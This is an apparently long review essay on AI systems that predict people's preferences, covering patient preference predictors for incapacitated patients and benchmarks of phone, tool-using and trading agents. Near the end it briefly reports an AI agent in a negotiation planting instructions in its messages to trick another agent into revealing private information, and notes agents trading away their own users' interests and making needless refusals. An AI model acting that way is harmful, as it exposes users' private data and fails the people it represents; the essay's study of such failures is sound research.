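The abstract doesn't report GPT-4's accuracy without any earlier choices, or the accuracy of always guessing the most popular choice. Most people presumably want more years of good function and a shorter wait, so many answers may have been easy to guess. Four extra choices added only 4.5 points, so much of the 80% probably came from knowing what patients generally want. The abstract also omits the best possible score, which the researchers could estimate because they know each simulated patient's true weights.

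GPT-4's average confidence rose from about 76 to 79 out of 100, close to its actual accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for a system that has to decide when to ask the patient, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's confidence was lower on the choices it got wrong.

In a harder, related test, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, the same team simulated 50 people with a history of cancer, who chose between treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 predicted only 53% of choices correctly after seeing five example choices, 64% after ten, and about 70% in the main experiments, which used 28. The researchers compare the 70% figure to the accuracy of surrogates, who decide for patients who can't. GPT-4 was least reliable when the treatments were closely matched, which is when knowing the individual matters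 most.

Simulated patients also make both tests easier than real patients would, because their choices follow a formula with fixed weights. A stronger test would have real patients make the same choices twice, then compare GPT-4 with the most popular answer and with a logit model fitted to each patient's earlier choices.

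## Treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision comes up. Somebody else then has to choose for them, and may not be able to ask them what they want.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes one such patient, S, a 26-year-old married woman. A cardiac arrest deprived her brain of oxygen, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

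The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which surrogates should choose what the patient would choose if she could. If S had written an advance directive, a document with instructions for this situation, her surrogates should follow it. Without one, they should infer her wishes from her values, past choices and remarks. If they know nothing about her wishes or values, they should do what is in her best interests. Most people never write a directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision.

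### How often surrogates are right

Researchers test surrogates by asking one person what they would want in hypothetical situations and asking their surrogate to guess the answers. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies from 1966 to 2005, which found that surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time and often projected their own wishes onto the patient.

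The 68% figure is an average over easy and hard questions. Surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, as Earp and colleagues note, and the patient's own values matter most in those cases.

Meier and colleagues asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes. Their accuracy ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On the three questions about medical treatments, they averaged 1.9 correct answers. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. This group was more accurate than the others, but many of them were still overconfident. Earlier research suggests that discussing these wishes in advance may not make surrogates much more accurate.

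### Predicting from people like the patient

The idea that a computer might do better goes back to at least 2007. KevinMD's *Interesting study from New Scientist* (2007) describes the finding behind it, that most people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and most don't want it if the chance is lower.

A single rule for all patients works well when nearly all of them want the same thing. In the Swiss survey, 94.6% of respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging measures if they were incapacitated and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain capacity. This result fits the 1% rule only if respondents took "unlikely" to mean almost no chance, so the wording of the question matters a lot.

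For questions that divide people, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, record characteristics such as age, gender and religion, and use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. If most young women with a background like S's said they would refuse a feeding tube, the predictor would predict that S probably would too. Rid and Wendler suggested using it as a discussion aid, as a default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a stronger default that surrogates need a compelling reason to override.

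*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) presents the first machine-learning version of a patient preference predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

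In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. A model that answered yes for everyone would be right about 63% of the time, so the best model improved on that by only roughly seven percentage points.

The podcast Code & Cure, in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, reports that partners scored around 58%, which is worse than always answering yes, and that many said they didn't know. If, for example, a fifth of them gave that answer and the researchers counted it as wrong, the partners who did answer would have been right 72.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best model. The low score may therefore show that partners often don't know, and that a model that always answers gets credit for guessing.

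The podcast also reports that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and personal values. For example, suppose that 80% of younger people and 40% of older people want resuscitation, and that the two groups are the same size. Always predicting yes is right 60% of the time, while predicting yes for the young and no for the old is right 70% of the time. But predicting by age is wrong about the 40% of older people who want resuscitation, and they would die without receiving it.

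Whether doctors should act on the prediction depends on how bad each mistake is. For an older patient in this example, withholding resuscitation has a 40% chance of being wrong, and attempting it has a 60% chance. If wrongly withholding it is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly attempting it, doctors should attempt it for every patient. The predictor would then change no decisions, even though it is 10 points more accurate than always answering yes.

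Some of the survey answers may also rest on a factual mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues' *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (2023) reports that older Swiss adults who overestimated survival after resuscitation were more likely to want it. Only 9.3% of participants correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. A doctor can correct this mistake before asking what a patient wants, but a predictor trained on the survey answers will reproduce its effects.

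### Training a model on the patient's own words

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and past treatment decisions. They could give some material more weight by repeating it during training. A P4 would predict S's choice, how certain she would be and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S would want to keep the feeding tube even if most women like her would not.

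The early evidence came from models fine-tuned on philosophers' published work. These models imitated the philosophers' style and arguments convincingly, but this is weak evidence that a model can predict treatment choices, since someone can write thousands of emails without revealing their views on feeding tubes. Basu found that clinical models may adjust their advice only slightly even when patients state their values outright.

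*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 defence of the proposal by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, cites two newer results. One is the Swiss study, which they call a preliminary "P4-like prototype". But its models learned from a population survey, not from any patient's own writing, so it supports Rid and Wendler's approach more than the P4. The other is Park and colleagues' interview-based twins, but the twins' 85% accuracy is relative to how consistent people's own answers were, and twins in other studies did poorly at telling individuals apart.

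*Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" toward ever more personalised predictors, driven by the assumption that more detailed data will make predictions more accurate. The Swiss results only weakly support this assumption, because richer data improved accuracy less than one might expect and much of the accuracy still came from basic demographics.

### Training on dilemmas instead of emails

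A person's answers to relevant dilemmas should reveal more about their treatment preferences than their emails do. The National University of Singapore is developing a P4 that uses such answers. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, it learns from structured scenarios how someone's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, change with the circumstances. It then suggests treatments for new situations and shows which values led to each suggestion.

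Suppose such a system correctly predicts 80% of the answers that 12 patients give to yes-or-no questions about treatment. We need the right comparison to judge that result.

That is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It is also above the 68% average for surrogates, but those surrogates answered different questions about different people. The relevant comparison is with the surrogates of the same 12 patients, answering the same questions.

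Twelve pairs of patients and surrogates can settle that comparison only if the result is lopsided. If the model and the surrogate were equally good at predicting the patient, each would have an even chance of being better in any given pair. The model would therefore have to predict better than the surrogate in at least 10 of the 12 pairs for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A model that really was better for 70% of patients would reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time.

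The accuracy would also be uncertain. If the 80% came from 60 answers, five for each patient, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 88%. The true range would be wider, because answers from the same person tend to be similarly hard to predict. A test of this size can therefore show that a method beats guessing, but can't measure its accuracy precisely.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, gives some reason to think that training on a person's choices is a good approach. Putting 20 of someone's own choices into a language model's prompt did little or nothing to improve its predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the other choices, or 76% in a version that allowed people to be undecided. The 20 choices therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't use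 well. A P4 should also have to beat a simple model fitted to the same answers, because the simple model would be cheaper and easier to inspect.

### What people said about training their own proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to such a system. The study's prototype, ACPAgent, uses GPT-4o to speak for someone in advance care planning, the process of working out and recording wishes for future treatment. Fifteen people in Singapore aged 40 or over told it what mattered to them and then went through five scenarios about resuscitation. These ranged from a treatable infection to having weeks left to live while relatives disagreed about what to do.

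Participants agreed with the agent on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). Kenny Choo, who led the research, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating this as a measure of success, because people may have deferred to the agent, or the agent may simply have been agreeable.

Participants made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation. In about 12% of cases, the recommendation differed from the participant's first choice and the participant then switched to it. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time. The scenarios also shaped most choices. If nearly everyone wants resuscitation for a treatable infection and few people want it in their last weeks, an agent with no personal information could also score well.

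The remaining disagreements were about guilt toward family, whether the family could afford care, and the real odds of recovery. Some participants wanted the agent to draw out their wishes or teach them about planning. Others imagined a legal proxy that would defend their wishes in a family conflict, or a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's preferences over time and speaks up for them, but leaves the final decision to people.

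One participant said the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling", a phrase that became the paper's title. Choo warns that someone who borrows the agent's words may also adopt its position. But an agent may still be better than a stranger or nobody, which Choo argues are the realistic alternatives for people who have no one they trust to decide for them. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name such a person.

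### Do group statistics respect a patient's autonomy?

Suppose a population-level predictor is right that S would refuse the feeding tube. Some philosophers argue that relying on it would still fail to respect her autonomy, because a decision on her behalf should use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself. S might have thought about her faith or her family, but she would hardly have decided by looking up what other women her age choose.

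One reply is that patients also have preferences about how others decide for them. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part in decisions if an accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% were opposed. In a separate study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. Consulting the statistics respects S's wishes if she would have wanted her family to do so, but not if she would have opposed it, however accurate the prediction is.

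A P4 is supposed to avoid the objection by drawing on S's own material, but critics doubt that it would. Starke and Jox argue that respecting S requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, and that this understanding comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues answer that a model may understand reasoning in some sense without being conscious, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. Mertes, another critic, argues that AI can only make probabilistic inferences about groups, whatever data it has about the individual.

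Mertes's objection would also apply to human surrogates. If S's husband reasons that she hated hospitals and so would refuse the tube, he is also relying on what he knows about people in general. No surrogate could infer an unstated wish without doing this. The better question is how much a prediction depends on facts about S, and whether her family can tell.

Funer and Hempeler make a different argument, which would apply even to a perfect predictor. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in treating an advance directive as an act, like giving consent, and not merely as evidence of what someone wants. If S had signed a directive asking for the tube, a prediction that she would prefer to refuse it shouldn't override the directive. Supporters of the P4 accept that directives come first. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping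 people write directives as into predicting their preferences, though they acknowledge that many attempts to promote advance care planning have had low uptake.

The two aims can be combined. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. The person's approval would turn the prediction into a decision, although the people who changed their minds to agree with ACPAgent show that approval isn't always independent.

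*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes that preference predictors could also be used to improve decisions about a patient's best interests.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma for the P4. Either S's emails and records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they don't. If they do, her family should read that evidence themselves. Fine-tuning a model on it would only make it less useful, because the model can't show the context of a remark, such as whether S made it last month or ten years ago, to a friend or to a doctor, or as a joke.

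If the evidence doesn't exist, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns from its general training, such as a link between the films people watch and the treatments they refuse. This is the population-level approach again, except that the answer sounds like S. Her family may be too distressed, or know too little about the technology, to realise that it isn't based on her own views.

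Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead. It would search S's files for relevant statements and quote them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Her family and doctors would then interpret them.

Marchegiani also argues that Park and colleagues' results do not support the P4, because their twins had the interview in the prompt, whereas a P4 would learn through fine-tuning. This objection is fair, because fine-tuning made the twins in Ahn and colleagues' analysis match individuals less well.

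The dilemma is weak because evidence can be informative without stating a preference. Suppose S left ten messages, none of them about feeding tubes. Seven are each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the tube, and three are each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would accept it. Any one message would raise the probability of one choice only from 50% to 60%. If the messages are independent clues, Bayes' rule combines them into odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, an 84% chance that S would refuse. A relative reading the messages one at a time could easily conclude that they show nothing about S's preference.

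In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, for example, no single kidney choice shows how someone weighs every feature of a patient, but a model fitted to all 20 choices can recover much of that weighting. If a system only retrieved the choices, the family would have to work out the weighting themselves.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.5 has to come from data about other people, so the inference isn't purely personal. That is true, and anyone who thinks autonomy rules out such data should reject the P4. But this objection concerns how the P4 reaches its answer, and doesn't show that the answer would be unhelpful. The retriever also has a problem, because it leaves surrogates to interpret the evidence, and they tend to project their own wishes onto the patient.

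Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it doesn't answer the dilemma directly. They argue more generally that critics have found problems for designers and regulators to solve, and that only experiments can show whether a P4 beats the alternatives. A good experiment would give some surrogates a prediction, others the retrieved statements and others both, then compare their accuracy. It should also include patients whose files contain nothing relevant, to test whether the P4 can indicate when it lacks the information to make a prediction.

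### A prediction that nobody can check

A flight assistant's prediction can be checked against what the user books. Earp and colleagues explain why no method of predicting S's choice, human or artificial, can be fully validated. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she can't answer now. If her family stops treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards. If she recovers, the experience may have changed her enough to change her answer.

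Researchers therefore compare predictions with the hypothetical answers of people who can still decide. The Swiss resuscitation question was about what people would want in their current state of health, and 85% of Meier and colleagues' sample rated their health as good or better. Predicting those answers is different from predicting what the same people would want after a severe stroke.

The mismatch between hypothetical answers and real wishes also affects comparisons between methods. Suppose hypothetical answers to a yes-or-no question match people's real wishes 80% of the time, and prediction errors are unrelated to the mismatches. A model that predicts 80% of the hypothetical answers would be right about the real wish in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. A surrogate who predicts 68% of the hypothetical answers would be right in 61% of cases, so the model's lead would shrink from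 12 percentage points to about 7.

The lead could even disappear, because the errors may well be related. A husband who watched S change her mind during an earlier illness might get her old questionnaire answer wrong but her real wish right. A model trained on questionnaires has the opposite advantage, because it is scored against the same kind of answer it learned from.

Earp and colleagues suggest getting closer to the real decision by studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would record their preferences shortly beforehand, make predictions using only earlier data, and ask the patients again if they recover. This would be a much better test than surveying healthy people. But patients who refuse treatment and die can't be asked again, so the follow-up would include only survivors, who may be more grateful for treatment than the others would have been.

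## Phone and tool-using agents: acting on unstated preferences

Unlike S's family, a phone agent can still ask the person it acts for what they want, but knowing which questions to ask is hard. If Tom says "book my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from his past bookings, but not how many people are coming. Asking about every detail would save him little effort, but if the agent never asks, it will sometimes book a table of the wrong size.

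Ning, Cheng and colleagues at Apple and Ohio State University (2026) tested whether agents can tell these two kinds of detail apart in *iPrefBench*. They created 130 incomplete requests for a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. All the requests come from one fictional owner, Jordan Avery, whose activity log lists 3,051 past events such as bookings, payments and messages. Each missing detail is either inferable, meaning the log supports a clear answer, or ask-only, meaning only Jordan knows it. The agent reads the log, operates the apps by tapping and typing, and can send questions to a simulated user. The simulated user is another language model that knows Jordan's preferences and the details of each request, and is instructed to answer only what the agent asks.

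### From request to score

In one task, Jordan wants a table for dinner tomorrow at a nice Japanese restaurant. The agent can learn only by asking that the party is three people and the time is 7:30. The log shows that Jordan usually sits at the bar in an izakaya, a Japanese pub. One agent picked an izakaya that Jordan had visited before, then accepted the app's default of two people and the first free slot, at 7:00. It left the seating at "no preference", noted that everything matched the request, and confirmed the booking without asking Jordan anything.

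A language model then judges the attempt against a list of criteria. The agent gets credit for making a reservation, but the reservation has the wrong party size, time and seating. The attempt fails because the agent must meet every criterion to succeed.

Two further scores, totalled over all tasks, measure how well the agent asks:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

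precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all its requests for information

The izakaya agent asked about neither of the two ask-only details. In another task, Jordan wants to repay a friend for concert tickets. The agent asks which friend and how much, and learns that Jordan owes Theo $85. Those two requests cover both ask-only details. If the agent had also asked which payment app to use, which was already in the log, its precision on the task would have been two-thirds.

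### How seven agents did

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
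| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best agent completed 92% of the required actions but got fewer than half of the tasks fully right. Strict scoring explains part of that gap. Tasks have about five criteria on average, and an agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would get only 59% of such tasks fully right. But strict scoring is reasonable here, since a restaurant booking for two doesn't meet the needs of a group of three. With 130 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate is about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the ranking of the mid-scoring agents isn't reliable. Developers have released stronger models since.

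The scores for inferable details also partly reflect common sense. Without any of Jordan's history, Qwen 3.8-27B got about 35% of these details right. Providing the 50 most relevant events raised that to 63%, and adding the rest of the log did not raise it further.

### Why agents don't ask

Every agent scored 25 to 46 points lower on ask-only details than on inferable ones. Even the ask-only scores overstate how well the agents learned users' preferences. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of these details but got 39% right, so it must often have guessed correctly, although the researchers tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' defaults.

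Ning and colleagues read two agents' failed attempts and found that the agents sometimes didn't notice there was a decision to make. Asked to book a round trip in the next few days, one agent accepted the app's pre-filled dates. At other times they noticed that information was missing and guessed. When Jordan wanted a ride with friends, an agent assumed a group of at most four and booked a car with one seat too few. In its written reasoning, Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking the user, then gave reasons not to.

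More history didn't make agents better at asking questions. Qwen's recall fell from 34% to 21% as the researchers gave it more of the log. This is probably because an agent that sees a record of dinners for two assumes tonight's dinner is also for two, even though the record can't show who is coming. Agents did ask 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to ask when something on the screen blocks them, but not when they can fill in a missing detail themselves.

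Developers can change much of this behavior. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting, its recall rose from 26% to 85%, and it got 54% of tasks fully right instead of 39%. Its precision fell to 42.5%, or about one unnecessary question per task. The flight assistant's rule, which weighs the value of a question against the burden of asking it, would imply that this trade-off may be worthwhile for booking a flight but not for buying a bag of groceries.

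Asking first did not improve results on the inferable details, which stayed at about 74%. In one task, Jordan says to start recording "my usual morning workout". The log shows that Jordan switched from morning runs to morning bike rides over the past month, but the agent started recording a run. The benchmark would count a question about this as unnecessary. Many people would probably rather be asked than have their phone record the wrong sport, so some of the questions that lower an agent's precision may be sensible.

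### Ten hidden profiles and a hundred invented lives

A test with one owner can't show whether an agent adapts to different people. *UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten profiles abstracted from real people's interactions, with identifying details removed. One language model plays the user and another writes the reference answer, which lists the tools to call, their order and their settings. Both see the profile, but the model under test sees only the earlier conversation, the new request and the available tools. If the user asks for a hotel near an airport without giving a budget, the model has to find the budget in the earlier conversation or ask for it.

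GLM-5, the best of nine models, matched the reference answer 49% of the time. It scored 70% on a looser measure that accepts any valid way of completing the task. Yin and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that models can finish a task without deciding as the user would. That is partly right, but most tasks have only one reference answer, and another plan might suit the user equally well. In their review of failures, major errors such as missing steps and wrong tools far outnumbered slight departures from the user's preferences. However, a model can choose the wrong tool because it lacks general competence, not because it misjudges what the user prefers. All nine models did much worse when a task needed several tools, averaging 25% compared with 51% for one tool.

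They also found that the reference answers for different profiles almost never match, even when the tools are the same. This is weak evidence that the profiles determine the answers, because a language model can easily write two different plans for the same profile.

Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) built *P-ContextBench* around 100 invented people, expanding each from a demographic sketch through a simulated life-story interview. They then scattered 10,088 facts about these people through made-up messages and calendar entries without stating any outright. An illness, for example, might appear only as regular trips to the pharmacy.

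Some of the 4,810 test questions ask for a single fact. The questions closest to delegation are requests that conflict with something in the person's life. For example, a user who feels fine asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a few days, and the model should refuse and suggest asking the doctor.

| | iPrefBench | UserToolBench | P-ContextBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 invented | 10 based on real users | 100 invented |
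| What the model sees | Activity log | Earlier conversations | Messages and calendar |
| What it produces | Actions and questions | Tool calls and questions | Written answers |
| What earns credit | Meeting every criterion | Matching a reference plan | Matching an answer key, fully or partly |
| Best overall score | 48% | 49% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the five models that Brown and colleagues tested, scored 95% on facts from a single app and 64% on requests that conflict with the person's constraints. It got full credit on all three attempts for only 5% of those requests. The 64% includes partial credit and the 5% doesn't, so the gap between them may not show the lack of consistency that the researchers see in it. A model that earned two-thirds of the marks on every attempt would be perfectly consistent but never get full credit.

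Across the models, the most common error on these requests was failing to recognise the constraint, which accounted for 38% of failures. Needless refusals accounted for 14%, and unsafe actions for 9%. An agent that refused more often to protect its user would therefore add to the needless refusals, which are already more common than unsafe actions.

### Recalling a preference without using it

Agents can also fail to use a preference they remember. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured how often this happens across 1,000 preferences and 16 systems. Four were models that read the whole conversation history, and the other 12 searched or summarised it first.

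Each preference gets two tests in separate sessions. For someone with a pollen allergy, the recall test is a direct question, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The action test asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic and doesn't mention the allergy. A judge passes the answer if it takes the allergy into account better than the same model's answer without any memory. The utilisation rate is then:

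utilisation = preferences recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

When users had stated their preferences outright, Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of them but acted on only 71.9%. GPT-4o, a much older model, recalled 99.0% and acted on 37.7%. The best system overall, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled.

Claude recalled only 49% of preferences that came up in passing, as when someone asks for help with an email that happens to mention sneezing in the park. Preferences in a phone's records often appear this way, because few people write them down for an assistant to find.

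To see where the process breaks down, the researchers took 722 cases in which the small model GPT-4o-mini, combined with the memory system Mem0, recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and stores them. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 31% of the cases. For the rest, the researchers stated the preference in one plain sentence, which fixed another 53% of the total. The remaining 16% failed even then. So a plain reminder of the relevant preference just before the agent acts should prevent most of these failures, at least with a model like this one, but it's difficult to know which preference is relevant.

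Systems were least likely to act on preferences about health. They were second least likely to act on preferences about therapy and emotions, even though they recalled these best. Connecting an allergy with a picnic takes more reasoning than connecting a love of noodles with a restaurant.

The action test is somewhat noisy. When preferences came up in passing, GPT-4o-mini passed 14% of the action tests but recalled only 9% of the preferences, so some of its passes were lucky. A good answer could also fail if the answer without memory happened to suit the person just as well. These problems are too small to explain a gap of 28 points for Gemini or 61 for GPT-4o.

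Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well models apply a user's preferences. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found that models do well on multiple-choice questions about a user's preferences but score much closer to chance when they judge one option at a time. The researchers suspect that models pick the option that looks different from the others, which requires no information about the user.

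### Checking the judges and the simulated users

All of these benchmarks use language models in place of people, usually to play the user or grade the answers. Checks on the judges are encouraging. On 100 attempts at the phone tasks, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria and 97.0% of overall verdicts. Brown and colleagues' annotators agreed with their judge in more than 95% of 300 cases. Feng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for human evaluation of the recall test and 0.82 for the action test, where 1 is perfect agreement.

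Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, the simulated user and one of the competing agents on iPrefBench, which could have biased the results in its favour. But when Ning and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge instead, its verdicts matched Claude Sonnet 5's on 96% of attempts.

These figures show that a judge can apply an answer key, which is easy when the key gives details such as a booking for three people at 7:30. Agreement between judges can't show whether the key contains what a real person would have wanted.

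Simulated users are less reliable. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores them separately from the agents on τ-bench, a popular test in which a simulated customer talks to a company's service agent. Some simulated customers give their phone number before the agent asks for it. This error is hard to notice because it makes the task easier without changing how the agent is scored. Ning and colleagues checked for it by reading 89 exchanges between agents and the simulated Jordan. In 86 of them, Jordan's reply answered exactly what the agent had asked and invented nothing.

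A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. Models also tended to rate the agents more favourably than people did.

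An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that changing the simulator shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, about the size of the gap between the top two agents on iPrefBench. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

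This could bias the phone results in either direction. A real Jordan, asked which restaurant to book, might reply "the izakaya, 7:30, three of us" and save the agent two questions, or might be in a meeting and not reply.

### Agents that traded for real people

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded employees' belongings. Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

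People seemed content with the results. They rated the fairness of deals at about 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But they were employees of the company that makes the agents, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The ratings also don't show whether people would have done better trading for themselves.

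A hidden part of the experiment gives another reason to be careful with satisfaction ratings. Anthropic ran the market four times, and only one run determined what people actually exchanged. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real difference in satisfaction, but users can clearly be satisfied without getting a good price.

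Instructions affected the agents' manner more than their results. One employee's agent was asked to haggle as a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic presents this as an uncannily accurate reading of his taste, which it was, but the agent also failed to ask whether he needed another.

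The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents predicted the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. They also ranked ten books, and their agents ordered 61% of pairs the same way. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Random guessing would get 50%, and ranking the books by general popularity would probably do somewhat better, so the agents may have learned only a little about each reader. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

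According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that ranked lower for their own users so that everyone would get one. Some employees would have done the same for a colleague, but others would have wanted the better book.

Strangers may have more reason to cheat each other than colleagues swapping paperbacks do. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one, an agent planted instructions in its messages to try to trick the other agent into revealing private information. The more an agent knows about its user, such as the highest price they would pay, the more it could give away to the other side.

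## Everyday dilemmas: advisers that share a person's decision or reasons

A phone agent succeeds if it books the table its user wanted, but someone who asks for advice may not want to hear the answer they would have given anyway, and may care as much about the adviser's reasons as about its recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recommendation or the reasons matter more. An adviser can have either of two kinds of alignment without the other. Decision alignment means recommending the option a person's values favour, and reason alignment means arguing from the values the person puts first.

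### Three advisers and a birthday party

The researchers recruited 121 adults in the US and UK, who completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. Each item describes a person, and participants rated how much that person was like them. They then read eight dilemmas, each setting two values against each other, such as caring for friends and getting ahead at work. The researchers counted the option linked to a participant's higher-scoring value as the one the participant favoured. They didn't ask participants what they would choose.

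In one dilemma, the user's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party. The user is burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday. Suppose Miriam scores higher on caring for friends than on achievement, so her values favour going to the party. She would see these three replies:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya has always been there for her, and friends turn up when it matters |
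| Decision-aligned | Go to the party | Keeping commitments under pressure builds a reputation for competence |
| Reason-aligned | Stay home and prepare | An exhausted guest can't be warm or present, so she should reach out when she has more to give |

Each adviser remained the same type across all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They picked the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their favoured option when the argument for that alternative is based on values they hold.

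### A split vote

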